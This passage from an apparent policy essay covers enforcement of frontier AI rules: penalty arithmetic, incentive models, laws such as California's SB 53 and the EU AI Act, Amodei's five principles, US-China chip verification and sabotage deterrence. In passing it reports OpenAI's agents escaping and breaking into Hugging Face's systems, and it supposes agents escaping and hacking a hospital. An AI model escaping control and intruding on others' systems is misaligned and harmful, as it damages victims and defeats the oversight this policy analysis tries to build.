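A government can bind a developer that refuses to sign any pledge. It can also punish a developer that cheats without requiring the others to give up their own precautions, as retaliation among the five developers did. But national rules don't apply abroad, and no higher authority can fine the United States or China.

### When a penalty works

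Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a restriction. Inspectors catch it with probability q, and it then pays a penalty F. On average it gains G − qF, so the penalty removes the temptation when

qF > G.

Suppose a company can gain $200 million in early sales by skipping two months of tests. If inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter the company. If they catch four in five, it need only exceed $250 million. Better inspections can therefore replace heavier fines, but fines can make up for weak inspections only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

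A regulator that discovers the breach before launch can also block the release, so the developer loses the $200 million gain. The fine then only has to exceed G(1 − q)/q, which is $800 million when inspectors catch one breach in five and $50 million when they catch four in five. Blocking is most useful when the gain is too large for any fine to match.

In the five-developer game, the gain from defecting was always 1, so with a 25 per cent chance of detection, a penalty of just over 4 would lead all five to test.

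### Rewards and penalties in the race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues added penalties and rewards to their model of a race between safe and unsafe teams. Some safe teams give up speed to slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the press or refusing to work with it. Others do so to help a safe rival, perhaps by lending it staff.

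As before, an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and p is its chance of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The table applies the model to five policies.

| What safe teams do | Cost to their own speed | Safety tends to win when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 78% |
| Speed up a safe rival by 1 | 1 | 78% |
| Speed up a safe rival by 3 | 1.5 | 44% |
| Slow an unsafe rival by 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
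| Slow an unsafe rival by 1 | 0 | Any level |

Rewards help only if they add more speed than they take away, but penalties can help even when they are wasteful. In the fourth row, for example, neither team finishes, yet the dilemma zone disappears because an unsafe team can no longer win by meeting a safe one. Both policies invite free riding, though. Safe teams that leave the punishing or rewarding to others do at least as well as those that do it themselves, and once these free riders are common, unsafe teams can return.

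The last row is the closest to a government penalty, since it costs careful companies nothing. It also suppresses unsafe development when p is below 33 per cent, where both racers would gain from speed. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, which rewards did not cause. They recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and penalties once it is clearly high. But their measure of welfare again counts only the racers, so a government that also cares about bystanders should turn to penalties sooner.

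The results also held when unsafe teams lost a round's earnings each time they were caught. A fine on those earnings hardly matters when the final prize is much larger than anything a team earns along the way.

### What a regulator has to know

Regulators seldom know as much about a model as the company that built it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave this as a reason Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws. He feared that rules written before the dangers were clear would miss the real ones. The main policy instruments differ in how much regulators need to know to use them.

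| Instrument | What the regulator or court must know |
|---|---|
| Licensing | Before work starts, whether this developer can do it safely |
| Mandatory testing | Which dangers to look for, and what result is too dangerous |
| Liability | After an accident, who caused it and whether they took reasonable care |
| Subsidies for safety work | Which work really reduces the danger |

Licensing requires the most foresight, because officials have to judge the risk in advance. *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper by Mingdong He, who prefers rules that forbid particular conduct to rules that require a licence to act. He argues that licensing suits medicines but not frontier AI research, and points to evidence that the burden of Europe's data protection law fell steadily with company size. Testing requires less foresight but depends on clear results, which Anthropic's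 tests of biological knowledge did not produce.

Courts can wait until harm has happened, but the prospect of a lawsuit deters a company less when the damage could exceed what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion because it can't pay more than it is worth. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk. Mowshowitz considers liability vital, but insufficient for much the same reason.

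A subsidy of just over 1 per developer would be enough to secure restraint in the five-developer game. Officials would still have to check that each recipient performed its tests, so subsidies require as much inspection as penalties. Grants for safety research are easier to supervise, but a company can accept one and continue racing its competitors.

### Laws already in force

The laws that now bind frontier developers mostly require disclosure.

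| Law | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
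| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Illinois has passed a similar transparency bill, SB 315, which Anthropic supported.

California's $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than that, by the inequality above, even if the state caught every one. OpenAI spent several times as much on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The law relies more on embarrassment than on the fine. Europe's fines are more serious. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, which would deter a breach worth up to €180 million if the European Commission caught one in five. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. None of these laws requires a developer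 to get permission before training a model or limits how fast it may develop one.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted licensed testers to examine them for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and the government to be able to block a release. In November he went further and proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

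1. Companies would assess a new model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its internal use or its training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
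4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together nearly amount to a licence to train. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thought that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

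The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. AI already writes code and filters data for its developers, and he wants the law to set a limit somewhere between such uses and full self-improvement. If a new model made research 50 per cent faster, a company that secretly used it throughout a 90-day wait would gain 45 days of extra progress. With a model that made research 10 per cent faster, it would gain only 9 days. Companies would therefore be most tempted to cheat with the models for which the wait matters most. Only someone inside the company could see the cheating, so the fourth principle depends on the third.

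A company could also release its improvements in small steps, none of them "significant". When the AI Futures Project estimated how much time the rule would gain, it assumed the rule would cover every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

For the fifth principle, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. He now prefers thresholds based on what models can do, because these reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland and his colleagues prefer the cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how it might work. Companies would regularly disclose what they use their chips for, an independent auditor would check the figures, and capabilities research would get no more than a fixed share of the computing power. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay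 an explosion in AI progress by a year, which they consider too short.

A regulator enforcing a cap has to count chips and sort their uses, which looks easier than deciding whether a model is too dangerous, as a threshold requires. However, companies would have strong reason to label their research as safety work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that politicians will turn to a bad method if no one works out a good one.

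OpenAI's essay of the same day proposed shared limits but named no enforcer, Parekh notes. In a prisoner's dilemma, such limits would fail.

Congress may take up the subject in January 2027, when Democrats gain control of both houses, but a bill would normally need President Trump's signature. California could act first. On 8 December 2026 a state senator introduced SB 27, which would impose a research cap and a waiting period from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model.

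### When the players are states

A national rule can solve the dilemma among a country's own companies but leave its government in a new one with other governments. Suppose three of the five developers are American and two are Chinese. Each one that tests still loses 3 and gives every developer, itself included, 2. A test by an American company therefore gives American companies 6 in total, and a test by a Chinese company gives Chinese companies 4. Both gains exceed the loss of 3, so in this case each government would do better to require its own companies to test even if the other did not.

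The dilemma returns if testing also gives the other country an advantage. Suppose each developer that tests loses its own country a further 4, which the other country gains. If both governments require testing, the United States is better off by 17 and China by 18 than if neither does. Yet the United States could gain 3 by dropping its rule, and China could gain 6. In these terms, the argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China is a claim about the size of this loss. If the loss were below 1 per developer, each government would gain from requiring testing even if the other did not.

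Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Lifland and colleagues had put an international deal first in their detailed plan, but later thought it might be good to start with domestic rules.

### What the United States and China could check

No court can make either state pay F, so an agreement has to rest on trust or on penalties the states impose themselves, like the trade bans in the ozone treaty. Either way, each state needs to know whether the other is complying.

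Governments could start most easily by tracking chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make, so governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check where it is. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and the power supply roughly indicates their size.

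Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would compare the two. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the registered chips, checking 300 at random would give them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that took part.

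That figure is useless if the run uses smuggled or secretly made chips that were never registered. A waiting period like Amodei's would also be harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a model helping researchers may look much like one serving customers from the outside.

Inspectors would also have to enter buildings that both governments consider sensitive. One precedent is a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, under which American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out. They could do this without learning how to build the missiles, and inspectors of AI facilities would need a similarly narrow task.

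### A hotline and two proposals

So far the United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

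Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

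A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, though it can't be used to verify anything because each side decides what to report. If American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's, Beijing might think the break-in was a deliberate attack unless someone called. Regular contact might also build some of the trust that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

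Two proposals made in November would include countries that the White House accord and the Paris Call left out. On the 23rd the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. Neither proposal yet includes a penalty or a limit on speed.

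### The threat of sabotage

States could also deter one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that a state should make this threat if it saw a rival rushing to build superintelligence. The state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and escalate to bombing data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to sabotage any attempt. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

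States could use sabotage to penalise each other without a world government. The main objection is that they would not know when to use it. A rush to build superintelligence could look like ordinary research in data centres that were already running, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting without proof might mean attacking a nuclear power by mistake.

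False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a dash, and that spies detect 80 per cent of real dashes but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary years. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be real. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 81 per cent of alarms would be real, but the inspectors would need permission from the government whose data centres were under threat.
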